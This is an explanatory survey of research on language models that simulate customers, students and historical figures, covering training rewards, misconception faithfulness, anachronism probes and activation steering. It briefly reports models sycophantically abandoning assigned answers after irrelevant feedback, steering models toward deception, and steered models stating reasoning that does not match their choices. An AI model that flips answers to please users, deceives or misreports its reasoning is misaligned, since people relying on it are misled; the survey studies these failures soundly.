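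reward = (2.0*e* + 1.5*p* + 1.0*n* + 0.5*c*) / 5

Suppose each score is between 0 and 1. A customer who does everything right gets a reward of 1. One who shows the behaviour naturally but at the wrong moment gets (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. One who gets everything right except the facts of the scenario gets 0.9. The reward therefore depends much more on the behaviour than on the facts, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee that a customer has respected every constraint.

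The program halves the reward if the model describes the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by writing "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The larger version of MIMESIS did this in 41% of its first attempts, but the problem had largely disappeared after 50 of the 500 training steps.

Rewarding good timing can prevent some conflicts. A customer who is supposed to add new requirements has to wait until the agent has achieved something, and can give the date and the number of travellers in the meantime. But if the assigned behaviour is not answering requests for clarification, the right time for it is when the agent asks for a fact. If the agent asks for an order number and the customer gives it, the reply might get full marks for naturalness and consistency but none for behaviour or timing, for a reward of only 0.3. The reward therefore trains the model to withhold the required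 answer, though the judge does require that the customer has the missing information.

On scenarios kept out of training, the larger model's score for showing the behaviour rose by 0.32, to 0.85, and its score for timing rose by 0.36, to 0.84. Naturalness also improved, and consistency rose by 0.03. Training rewarded these same scores, so the gains show that the model learned to meet the judge's criteria. In the neutral scenarios, it scored at least 0.98 for staying cooperative, so it had not become difficult by default.

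### Would a real customer supply every fact?

Most customers want the booking, so unlike a hostile witness, they have a reason to supply the date, though they may not do so promptly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) notes that people talking to AI models sometimes put only partial effort into each message and refine their requests as they go. A simulator that gives facts late and in pieces is therefore more realistic than one that states everything clearly at once.

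Real people are still harder to serve than most simulated ones. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent, running on GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with customers played by three leading models. Missing facts don't seem to be the main reason. On a measure of how much information customers give and when, GPT-5.5 as the customer matched people slightly better than the larger MIMESIS (89.8 against 87.6 out of 100). MIMESIS reacted more like people to the agent's mistakes (92.5 against 82.8), and agents' success rates with it were also much closer to those with real people. These scores are averages over many conversations, so a few customers could still have never given a crucial fact.

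One retail scenario shows what can happen when nothing guarantees that the simulated customer will supply the facts. Aarav Anderson wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, but he is a private person who is reluctant to share information "unless it's absolutely necessary". The human who played him asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them without hesitation, so they didn't show the assigned reluctance. The larger MIMESIS refused repeatedly, offered only the order number, and eventually asked for a transfer to someone else. The agent couldn't proceed without checking who he was, so sharing the information was necessary and the instruction no longer called for a refusal.

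Shim and colleagues' program would have made Aarav give every detail listed in his goal before he left. But some real customers abandon a request before the assistant has dealt with it, and Phan and colleagues include this in their list of behaviours. A company would want to know if its agent's clumsy questions drove customers away, and it can't learn this from a simulator that has to supply every fact before leaving. Developers could keep the conversations that fail the check and report them separately, instead of rerunning them until they pass.

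## Simulated students who must keep a mistaken belief

A model playing a student is more likely to fail by giving the correct answer than by not answering, the usual failure with an evasive witness or a reluctant customer. The student's content label is a misconception, such as a faulty method for adding fractions, and it requires the wrong answer that the method produces. But the model can work out the right answer, and the teacher's question prompts it to do so.

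Teachers in training use simulated students to practise finding out how a child is thinking, and developers use them to test and train AI tutors. Neither use works if the student's misconception disappears as soon as someone asks about it. PatientAct protected a client's secrets by leaving them out of the model's input, but that method can't remove what a model already knows about fractions. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the problem of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. A model playing a historical figure has a similar problem when asked about events after the figure's death, but a simulated student must also give a particular wrong answer.

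### A wrong answer that fits the belief

*The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*, a review of research on children's mathematics by Siegler, Im and colleagues, gives 1/2 + 3/4 = 4/6 as a common mistake. The child adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The right answer is 5/4, and 4/6 can't be right because it is smaller than 3/4. Still, 4/6 is a fraction, which is the kind of answer the question requires, and it follows from the child's mistaken belief about how to add fractions.

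The same belief settles what the student should say to other questions:

| The teacher asks | Fits the belief | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| What is 3/5 + 2/3? | 5/8 | 19/15, which is right, or 7/9, which is wrong for no clear reason |
| What is 1/2 × 3/4? | 3/8, which is right | Any wrong answer |
| How did you get 4/6? | "1 and 3 is 4, and 2 and 4 is 6." | "I forgot to find a common denominator." |

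The multiplication row is the easiest to get wrong. Working on the tops and bottoms separately is the correct way to multiply fractions, so a student who does this in every problem should get the correct answer, 3/8. A model that gives a wrong answer here just to seem weak is not applying its label correctly.

Yuan and colleagues' three requirements for a simulated student cover all these cases. The student should apply the misconception wherever it is relevant, make mistakes and give explanations that follow from it, and otherwise perform at the expected level. The idea that errors can follow rules is much older. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) studied faulty subtraction methods, which they called bugs, and distinguished them from slips, which are unintended mistakes. A researcher who knows a child's bug can predict which problems the child will get wrong and even the digits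 of the wrong answers.

### When the student should change the answer

A simulated student can give up a misconception when the teacher's explanation addresses it. Suppose the student adds 1/2 and 3/4 and gets 4/6, and the teacher explains that halves and quarters are pieces of different sizes, so the student can't just count them together. A student who then changes the answer to 5/4 has responded to the explanation. But if the teacher gives irrelevant advice about division and the student still changes the answer to 5/4, the correction must have come from the model's own knowledge. A trainee teacher would wrongly conclude that the advice had worked, and an AI tutor trained on such students could earn full marks without ever diagnosing a mistake.

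*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) uses the term misconception faithfulness for a simulated student keeping a misconception until feedback addresses it. The standard also requires selective updating, which means changing the answer in response to relevant feedback but not to other feedback.

In their test, the model is given a maths problem and a wrong answer, and told that it is a student who believes the answer is correct. It is then given the teacher's feedback, followed by "So what do you think the answer is?" An LLM judge extracts the revised answer from the reply. Each problem comes with three kinds of feedback. The first two examples below are invented, and the third is close to Do and colleagues' fixed wording.

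| Feedback | Example for 1/2 + 3/4 = 4/6 | What a faithful student does |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: addresses the actual misconception | "Halves and quarters are different sizes. Can you count them together?" | Changes to 5/4 |
| Misaligned: addresses a different misconception | "Only turn the second fraction upside down when you're dividing." | Keeps 4/6 or questions the advice |
| Generic: says only that the answer is wrong | "That's not right. Can you try again?" | Keeps 4/6 or is unsure |

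Do and colleagues call a change to the correct answer a flip. If *F*<sub>T</sub>, *F*<sub>M</sub> and *F*<sub>G</sub> are the shares of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score (SFS) is:

SFS = *F*<sub>T</sub> − ½(*F*<sub>M</sub> + *F*<sub>G</sub>)

A student who flips 80% of the time after targeted feedback, 20% after misaligned feedback and 10% after generic feedback scores 0.65, which is 0.8 minus the average of the other two rates. Students who always flip and students who never flip both score zero, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the three rates.

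### Nearly every correction worked

Do and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They took about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. One, Malrule, pairs arithmetic problems with known faulty rules. The other comes from Eedi, a maths learning platform, and consists of real multiple-choice questions whose wrong options carry misconception labels. These are four of the results on Malrule:

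| Model | Flips after targeted feedback | After misaligned | After generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either collection, even when the prompt asked it to consider whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem. The Llama models' slightly higher scores don't show much understanding of the feedback. Llama 3.3 flipped less often when the feedback was generic, but it hardly distinguished relevant from irrelevant advice.

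In one reply, the correction came from the model's own knowledge rather than the teacher's feedback. The problem was |*x* + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative, and the student had answered 13. The misaligned feedback warned against splitting up the expression inside the bars. The model, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length, replied that it had "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative", which the teacher hadn't mentioned.

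Do and colleagues call this sycophantic problem solving, because the model solves the problem again at any hint of disapproval. Most replies explained the correction sensibly and few merely agreed, so a trainee reading one would have little reason to suspect that the feedback was irrelevant.

The models also had to explain the wrong answer before they received any feedback. Several of the stronger ones gave explanations that fit the misconception well but abandoned it after the feedback. A convincing first reply therefore doesn't show that a simulator will keep the misconception.

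Models that were better at solving the problems had lower scores. Part of this relationship is automatic, because Do and colleagues measured ability by the flip rate after generic feedback, and the SFS formula subtracts that rate.

A more serious limitation is that the test gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. The method behind 4/6 is easy to guess, but other wrong answers could come from several misconceptions, so the answer alone might not show which belief a model was supposed to defend.

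### Training a student to hold out

Do and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models to update selectively. GPT-4o-mini wrote three suitable replies to each piece of feedback, and a judge removed any that didn't show the intended behaviour. The models learned to imitate the rest through supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B's SFS rose by 0.56 on Malrule and 0.25 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 0.45 and 0.09. The flip rate fell sharply after misaligned and generic feedback but stayed fairly high after targeted feedback.

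A further round of training used reinforcement learning. After targeted feedback, the model earned 1 point for flipping and lost 1 for not flipping. After the other two kinds, it lost half a point for flipping and gained half a point for not flipping. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is:

⅓(2*F*<sub>T</sub> − 1) + ⅓(½ − *F*<sub>M</sub>) + ⅓(½ − *F*<sub>G</sub>) = ⅔ × SFS

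Raising the reward therefore raises the SFS. This training produced the highest score in most comparisons, and models trained on one collection also improved on the other.

In effect, the training teaches the model to put the misconception ahead of the correct answer until the teacher addresses it. But the test ends after one reply about the original problem. A trained student could defend 4/6 and then correctly answer 19/15 when the teacher asks for 3/5 + 2/3, and the test would not detect it.

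### Writing the misconception into the prompt

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils whose prompts did spell out the misconception. One pupil, Raphael, always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he thinks 325 − 74 = 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, the model gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

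Raphael's priority rule is also stricter than selective updating. If the teacher explains borrowing, he may follow directions, but he must return to his own method on the next problem. The exercise is meant to show how he thinks, so his designers didn't want him to learn. If he understood a good explanation and corrected himself, Do and colleagues would count the reply as a success, but here it is an error.

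Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations between teachers and three such pupils. Each conversation had at least one reply that broke the pupil's profile. In 67% of these errors in Raphael's exercise, he showed knowledge he shouldn't have had, and in 12% he noticed his mistake or learned from the teacher. Simulated pupils also sometimes knew too little, but this was less common.

The researchers then retested GPT-5.3-chat on teachers' questions it had previously answered too competently. Given only the question, it broke Raphael's profile 62% of the time. Given the earlier conversation as well, it did so about 90% of the time, possibly because some of those conversations already contained slips. The rate was 70% when it generated its side of the conversation afresh. In a science exercise, the rate rose from 22% for isolated questions to between 33% and 47% with a conversation. Because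 these questions had already caused failures, the rates don't show how often the simulated students fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that testing a simulated student with single questions will miss many failures.

More capable models generally broke the profile less often, which seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' results. The results may differ because these models had a detailed profile to follow, whereas Do and colleagues' models had to guess the misconception. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at length, it did slightly better on isolated questions but slightly worse in conversations.

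### StudentSim: resembling a student and responding to a tutor

A simulated student needs to start with realistic mistakes and also be able to learn from a tutor. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores these two properties separately. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely a simulator's answers match those of one real person. Guidance responsiveness measures how often the simulator moves from a wrong answer to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

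Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on records from many learners, then made a separate version for each of 60 people using that person's records. To count as faithful, the simulator had to choose the same chess move as the player, produce a similar pattern of errors in English essays, or choose the same answer to a multiple-choice maths question. GPT-5.4 received a description of each person and examples of their work instead of extra training.

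| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The two scores can differ widely for the same system. Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves, scored 0.45 for fidelity but 0.27 for responsiveness, because it can't read a tutor's advice. A combined score would hide that Maia2 imitates a player fairly well but is no use as a simulated student.

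However, a highly responsive simulator doesn't necessarily update selectively. Yang and colleagues gave the simulators only relevant guidance, so a model that corrects itself after any feedback could score very well. They also compared the revised answer with the correct one, not with what the real student did next. The maths score of 0.92 shows that StudentSim is easy to teach, but real students may need more than one explanation.

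Yang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to train tutors, and a tutor can't learn from a student who ignores good guidance. They used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, and experienced players found no seriously misleading errors in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The training with StudentSim also penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, so the more realistic student may not have caused the improvement.

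### Comparisons with real pupils

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real pupils had said at the same point in online maths lessons. Its seven measures included whether the two replies did the same kind of thing, whether both were correct, and whether they contained the same error.

When a real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same one only 2.2% of the time. Small fine-tuned models did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the same conversation, it matched only 19% of the errors. The prompted models were slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at matching whether a pupil's reply was correct, mainly because they, like the pupils, usually answered correctly. A simulator that makes almost no realistic mistakes can therefore score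 higher on this measure than one that makes more of them.

Trainee teachers have noticed the problem too. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 15 trainee teachers talked to Josh, a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Some complained that Josh was "being too smart" and "talking too much", which made it harder to draw out his thinking.

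Cao and colleagues tried three remedies: having other copies of a model criticise and revise each reply, fine-tuning on real classroom talk, and training on pairs of better and worse replies. All three improved on 40 replies that researchers had picked out as unnatural. Because these replies were chosen for being unnatural, almost any second attempt might have improved on them, and the researchers didn't rerun the original prompt as a comparison.

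Eight trainee teachers and researchers then tried all three versions. Three found Josh's uncertainty inconsistent, particularly when he said he didn't know something he had already shown he knew. Three also said that when he seemed very unsure, they began explaining the method instead of asking about his thinking. Making a student say "I don't know" more often hides the model's knowledge but also removes the misconception the teacher is supposed to find.

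*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular learner will do next, rather than to pretend to be that learner. The model can then use its knowledge of the right solution to work out where the learner will go wrong. It first infers what the learner can do and what error is likely, and program code turns these inferences into limits on the reply.

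In one example, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, but the system predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real learner did get the problem wrong, while three role-playing versions of the same model gave the correct answer of 12. In tutoring dialogues, the system reproduced real errors between 1.8 and 5.1 times as often as the best role-playing version.

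The role-playing versions sometimes scored higher than real students and sometimes lower. They averaged about 82% on a Brazilian science exam, where real students averaged 39%, but about 50% on one set of primary-school maths problems, where real pupils averaged 83%. Telling a model to act like a weaker student changes how many mistakes it makes, but doesn't ensure that it makes the same mistakes as that student.

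### Do real students keep their misconceptions?

Real students sometimes correct themselves for no obvious reason, so a simulator that occasionally drops its misconception may be more realistic than one that never does. Researchers disagree about how stable misconceptions are. *MalruleLib* (2026), which supplied the faulty rules for Do and colleagues' arithmetic problems, describes them as "remarkably stable". *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) argues that they need not be, at least in programming, where beginners may hold several fragile ideas at once.

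Children's work with fractions supports the second view. In one study that Siegler and colleagues describe, 65% of children used different strategies on at least one pair of almost identical problems, such as 3/5 × 1/5 and 3/5 × 4/5. Often one strategy was right and the other wrong. The children were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

*Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) followed 171 programming students through three exercises. Of the 27 who made a particular error in the first exercise, 63% made it later too, compared with 35% of the other students. Making the error early therefore predicted making it later, but more than a third of those who made it early didn't repeat it.

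Brown and VanLehn suggest one way errors might change without becoming random. A child who gets stuck partway through a subtraction may invent a way to continue, then forget it and invent a different one a few days later. They called this bug migration and had only anecdotal evidence for it at the time. A simulator could copy this by switching between related wrong methods, which would be more lifelike than repeating one error forever or jumping to the right answer.

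This is therefore a good objection to a student like Raphael, who can never learn. His fixed belief is still a reasonable simplification for a short exercise in diagnosing mistakes, since a trainee can test a guess about Raphael's method on the next problem. A developer testing an AI tutor has more reason to want a student who sometimes wavers.

Unpredictability doesn't justify the models' behaviour in Do and colleagues' test, because most of them gave the right answer more than nine times out of ten whatever the teacher said. A student can also update selectively and still make some spontaneous corrections. One who switches to the right answer 30% of the time after irrelevant or generic feedback and 80% after targeted feedback still has an SFS of 0.5. Do and colleagues didn't give the test to real children, so nobody knows what score would be realistic, but a score near zero would mean that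 explaining a child's mistake worked no better than saying "try again".

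## Characters asked about events after their death

A simulated student with a misconception has a wrong answer to give. A historical figure asked about events after their own death usually has no answer, though the model playing the figure often does. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, and the question "Who was the 41st U.S. president?" The correct answer is George H. W. Bush, which the model can supply but Monroe could not have known.

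The puzzled reply in this table is invented, and the others are close to Bai and colleagues' examples:

| Reply | Effect on the role | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| "George H. W. Bush." | Monroe knows something she couldn't have known | Answers it |
| "I don't know." | Keeps it, though anyone could have said this | Fits it but gives no name |
| "Forty-first? Kennedy's only the thirty-fifth." | Keeps it and shows when she lived | Fits it and explains why there is no name |
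| "I passed away in 1962, but if you had to know, it's George H. W. Bush." | Sets a limit and then breaks it | Answers it |

Declining to answer is coherent here, but a puzzled reply is probably better for a history lesson because it tells the pupil something about 1962. However, a user who wants Monroe's opinion of today's Hollywood needs the character to know about it. Bai and colleagues accept that some users might prefer a character who can discuss the present, so the developer has to choose a rule for which behaviour takes priority.

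They use the term concept incongruence for any request whose concepts have clashing boundaries, such as one to draw a unicorn with two horns. In the Monroe example, her lifespan clashes with the date of the event.

### A hundred characters and two questions

Bai and colleagues chose 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Mark Twain, Marie Curie and Elvis Presley. They told each model to play one of them and asked it either to name a president by number or to say who was president in a particular year. The years ranged from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after it.

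They took three measurements:

- The abstention rate is the share of replies in which the character declines or indicates a lack of knowledge.
- The answer rate is the share of replies that name a president.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among replies that don't abstain.

The first two needn't add up to 100%, because a reply can decline and then answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time.

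By default, Bai and colleagues expected a character to answer every question about the years before their death and abstain on every question about the years after it. They also expected perfect accuracy, since the models answered every question correctly without a role.

None of the four models came close to always abstaining when asked about events after their character's death. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7% of these questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6%. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano abstained on less than 3% and nearly always named a president. These results are from 2025, and the models are now old.

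Llama often declined to answer a question but gave the answer anyway. Its answer rate for events after the character's death was 93.8%. When asked about the 46th president, one simulated Marie Curie said she didn't know, then attributed the answer to her husband, who died in 1906: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

Accuracy also fell by about 8 percentage points for every model except Claude, which lost very little. When the question named a year, Llama and Claude abstained more often as the year moved past the character's death, with no sharp change at the death.

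The prompt may explain some of this. It instructed the models to play the role but also to "only output the answer to the questions", and it didn't mention the limits of the character's knowledge. A model that named the president was following the instruction to answer, even though it broke character.

### Two proposed causes

To abstain at the right point, a model has to compare the date of the event with the date of the character's death. Bai and colleagues suspected that the models lacked a reliable internal representation of death. They tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

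A probe classified people as dead or alive from Llama's activations, using 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people. It was almost always right when the prompt asked Llama to describe the person, but its accuracy levelled off at about 85% when the prompt told Llama to be the person. Similarly, when asked directly, Llama always answered correctly about whether someone else was dead, but was right only 88.9% of the time about the character it was playing.

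Some of those errors may come from playing the role well, though. A character in conversation is normally alive, so it is reasonable for a model playing Monroe to treat her as living.

Other probes predicted whether the character was alive in a given year. They did worse the closer the year was to the death, whether or not the model was playing a role, which fits the gradual rise in abstention. But probes on Gemma's activations also did worse near the death, even though Gemma almost never abstained. A vague death date might explain why a model abstains at the wrong time, but not why it hardly abstains at all.

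Bai and colleagues also suggest that accuracy falls because the role clashes with the model's knowledge of the world. They trained a probe to estimate the year from the model's activations as it processed questions about presidents' terms. Role-play raised the probe's typical error from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma, while the order of events stayed almost intact. Accuracy also fell in role-play as six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift.

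A second test fits this explanation less well. Bai and colleagues asked the characters whether creative works had come out in a given year. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%, but the probe's typical error on the works' release dates rose by only 0.4 years, which can hardly explain a 46-point loss. Some characters may have said "no" because the work didn't exist in their lifetime, and that answer would be counted as wrong.

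Bai and colleagues then gave the models the death year and told them to compare it with the date of the event and abstain if the event came later. This puts an applicability check like Roleplay-doh's into a single prompt. Abstention on questions about events after the character's death rose by 66 to 88 percentage points, depending on the model. However, accuracy fell by a further 6.5 to 13.7 points, so the characters made more mistakes when they did answer.

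The improvement shows that the models could use the dates once they were in the prompt. It doesn't establish that a poor representation of death caused the original failures, because the new prompt also added an instruction to abstain.

### Newer models

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested more recent models on a similar problem. They had models play 20 historical characters and asked them about 30 modern concepts in two separate runs. In one run, a model playing Shakespeare might be asked "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In the other, it might be asked "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" and given five possible answers, including "I cannot answer that question."

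They also asked the same characters about more recent people and fictional characters from the same part of the world. For example, they asked Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and who had taught her to play. The table shows how often a model said in one run that its character didn't know the subject, but in the other run chose an answer instead of declining.

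| Model | Modern concepts | Recent people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |

The two newest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, did well when asked about smartphones and badly when asked about Beth Harmon. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter, because the battery question assumes that Shakespeare owns a smartphone, an obvious anachronism, while "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" looks like ordinary trivia. Bai and colleagues' questions about presidents are also trivia, so GPT-5.5's 4.5% result doesn't mean that newer models would pass their test.

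The multiple-choice format also gave the models an option to decline and didn't let them respond with puzzlement in character. Good behaviour in one format may not carry over to another. In Zhang's tests of facts that a character couldn't have perceived, changing only the layout of the scene information raised one model's leaks of those facts from 0 to 62 percentage points above guessing.

GPT-4o correctly declined 10.4% of the questions about recent people when each was asked alone, but 80.6% when it had just said, in the same conversation, whether its character knew the person. Han and colleagues caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "No", though that might be good enough for someone building a simulator.

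### What a model treats as true while playing Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA. The role may stop the model from treating facts about DNA as true, or the model may still treat them as true and suppress them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked inside Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B for evidence of which happens.

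They used 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and an invented Victorian spiritualist. Darwin's prompt gave his era and manner of speaking and stated that he had no knowledge of DNA, so his denial followed an instruction. For each character, they wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds, including these four:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through an invisible aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
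| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Another set covered modern facts that the character couldn't have known.

A probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements then scored each claim from the model's activations. On the adjusted scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model treats as true, the score for the claim about the aether should move towards 1, and the score for the claim about drifting continents should move towards 0.

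Sturgeon and colleagues created the characters in several ways, from a prompt alone to extra training. When they trained Llama on 300 answers in character, the probe's score for the era's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards true, to 0.43. Statements that were both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. The probe can detect larger changes, since the score for false statements about historical atrocities moved by 0.28 in a version of Llama trained on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave much more broadly.

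The researchers also made each character state a false belief and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The characters trained on 300 answers defended their era's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, and claims that were both true and accepted in their era 64.9% of the time. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, Darwin says that the aether carries light. When challenged, he replies, still in character, "I confess I am no physicist," and withdraws the claim.

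Darwin's prompt also describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so his backing down could be good role-play. But modesty alone can't explain this behaviour, because it would make the characters give up true beliefs as readily as false ones.

The results for modern facts are the most relevant to the DNA question. When Llama was given its role only through a prompt, its probe scores fell for every kind of statement, even simple facts that people in any era would accept. Scores for modern facts fell by about as much as scores for facts the character would have known (1.73 against 1.61 in the probe's raw units). Scores for truths that the era rejected, such as continental drift, didn't fall significantly further either. The role therefore doesn't seem to mark modern facts as false, so Darwin's denial looks more like suppression than replacement.

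That evidence comes from the 30th of Llama's layers, the successive stages at which the network processes text. This is a weakness because, in a separate check, Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe did no better than chance at that layer on statements in chat format. At a layer where the probe did work, they got similar results for the trained characters, but they don't report the comparison for characters created by a prompt alone, which is the usual way to build a simulator.

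Open Character Training, a more intensive method, gave a different result. It teaches a model to prefer replies in character and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting Llama characters defended their era's false beliefs 62% of the time. They denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the probe gave lower truth scores to facts that their era had rejected. This training seems to have begun to replace the model's ordinary answer.

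### Suppressed knowledge can still affect a reply

A character may avoid mentioning a later event and still be influenced by it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asked them to forecast later events. The models had probably seen the outcomes of some events in training, while others had happened too recently to be included. If the instruction had worked, the forecasts would have been equally good for both groups of events.

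It closed only 48% of the gap. The models still forecast events from their training period better, even when their written reasoning contained no forbidden information. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps. The models weren't playing characters, but a simulated statesman from 1960 could have the same problem. He might never mention knowing that the Cold War ended, yet predict its end better than someone in 1960 would.

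Limiting what the model knows would avoid this conflict. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes conversations between people and a "1930-AI" whose knowledge stops at a point in the past. Participants often asked about the rights of women, minorities and immigrants, topics on which they probably expected the period's attitudes to differ from their own.

It remains unclear what happens to an ordinary model's knowledge in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed role-play conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which an AI eventually describes itself as a god. Using a probe for factual answers, they found that the model's representations of questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so false answers looked more factual than true ones. Its representations of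 basic science facts stayed roughly the same. The effect was much weaker when the model read a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction.

Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements one at a time, so their results don't rule out a similar reversal in a long conversation about heredity with a model playing Darwin. Facts about DNA would be part of the topic, and the model might stop treating them as true until the conversation ended.

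## Steering a model's activations: stronger traits, less coherent answers

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, whereas the probes in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests only read them. A developer who wants the model to play a hostile patient can leave hostility out of the prompt and instead adjust the model's internal numbers to make hostile wording more likely. The size of the adjustment controls how strongly the patient shows the trait, but too large an adjustment makes the writing less coherent.

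### Adding a trait as a direction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, its activations for that token form a long list of numbers, *h*. To find out how a trait changes those numbers, the developer collects some replies that show it and some that don't, usually by giving the model opposite instructions and the same questions. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions for each trait, which produced 200 replies. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the two averages:

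*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

As the model writes a new reply, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive coefficient α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. Doubling α doubles the push, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

Suppose a model had only two activations. If they average (3, 1) in hostile replies and (1, 2) in neutral ones, *v* is (2, −1). With α = 1.5, the program would change activations of (0, 4) to (3, 2.5).

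Basic steering adds the same amount to the model's activations at every token, whatever the question. It therefore has no priority rule, and neither does Shen and colleagues' network when its label is fixed from outside.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, showed that steering can change a model's decisions as well as its tone. In one game, the small model Qwen 2.5-7B received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered towards altruism with a coefficient of 3. Steering away from altruism worked less well, and the gifts grew again when the coefficient fell below −2. At extreme coefficients, the model sometimes stated reasoning that didn't match its choice and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

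### What happens as the coefficient rises

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, with steering coefficients from 1 to 20. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, its coherence (logical consistency and fluency) and its relevance to the question.

As the steering coefficient rose, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate setting and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the strongest settings. The trait score probably fell because an incoherent reply can't express much. A few formatting behaviours were exceptions and improved with stronger steering.

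Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Prompting has no equivalent of a steering coefficient of 20, so if these averages include the strongest settings, they exaggerate how much careful steering reduces coherence and relevance. But Bas and Novak found that steered replies often stopped addressing the question and only expressed the assigned behaviour, which is close to the conflict a role-playing model faces.

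Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others. These are the average trait scores for Llama in four of the five categories:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

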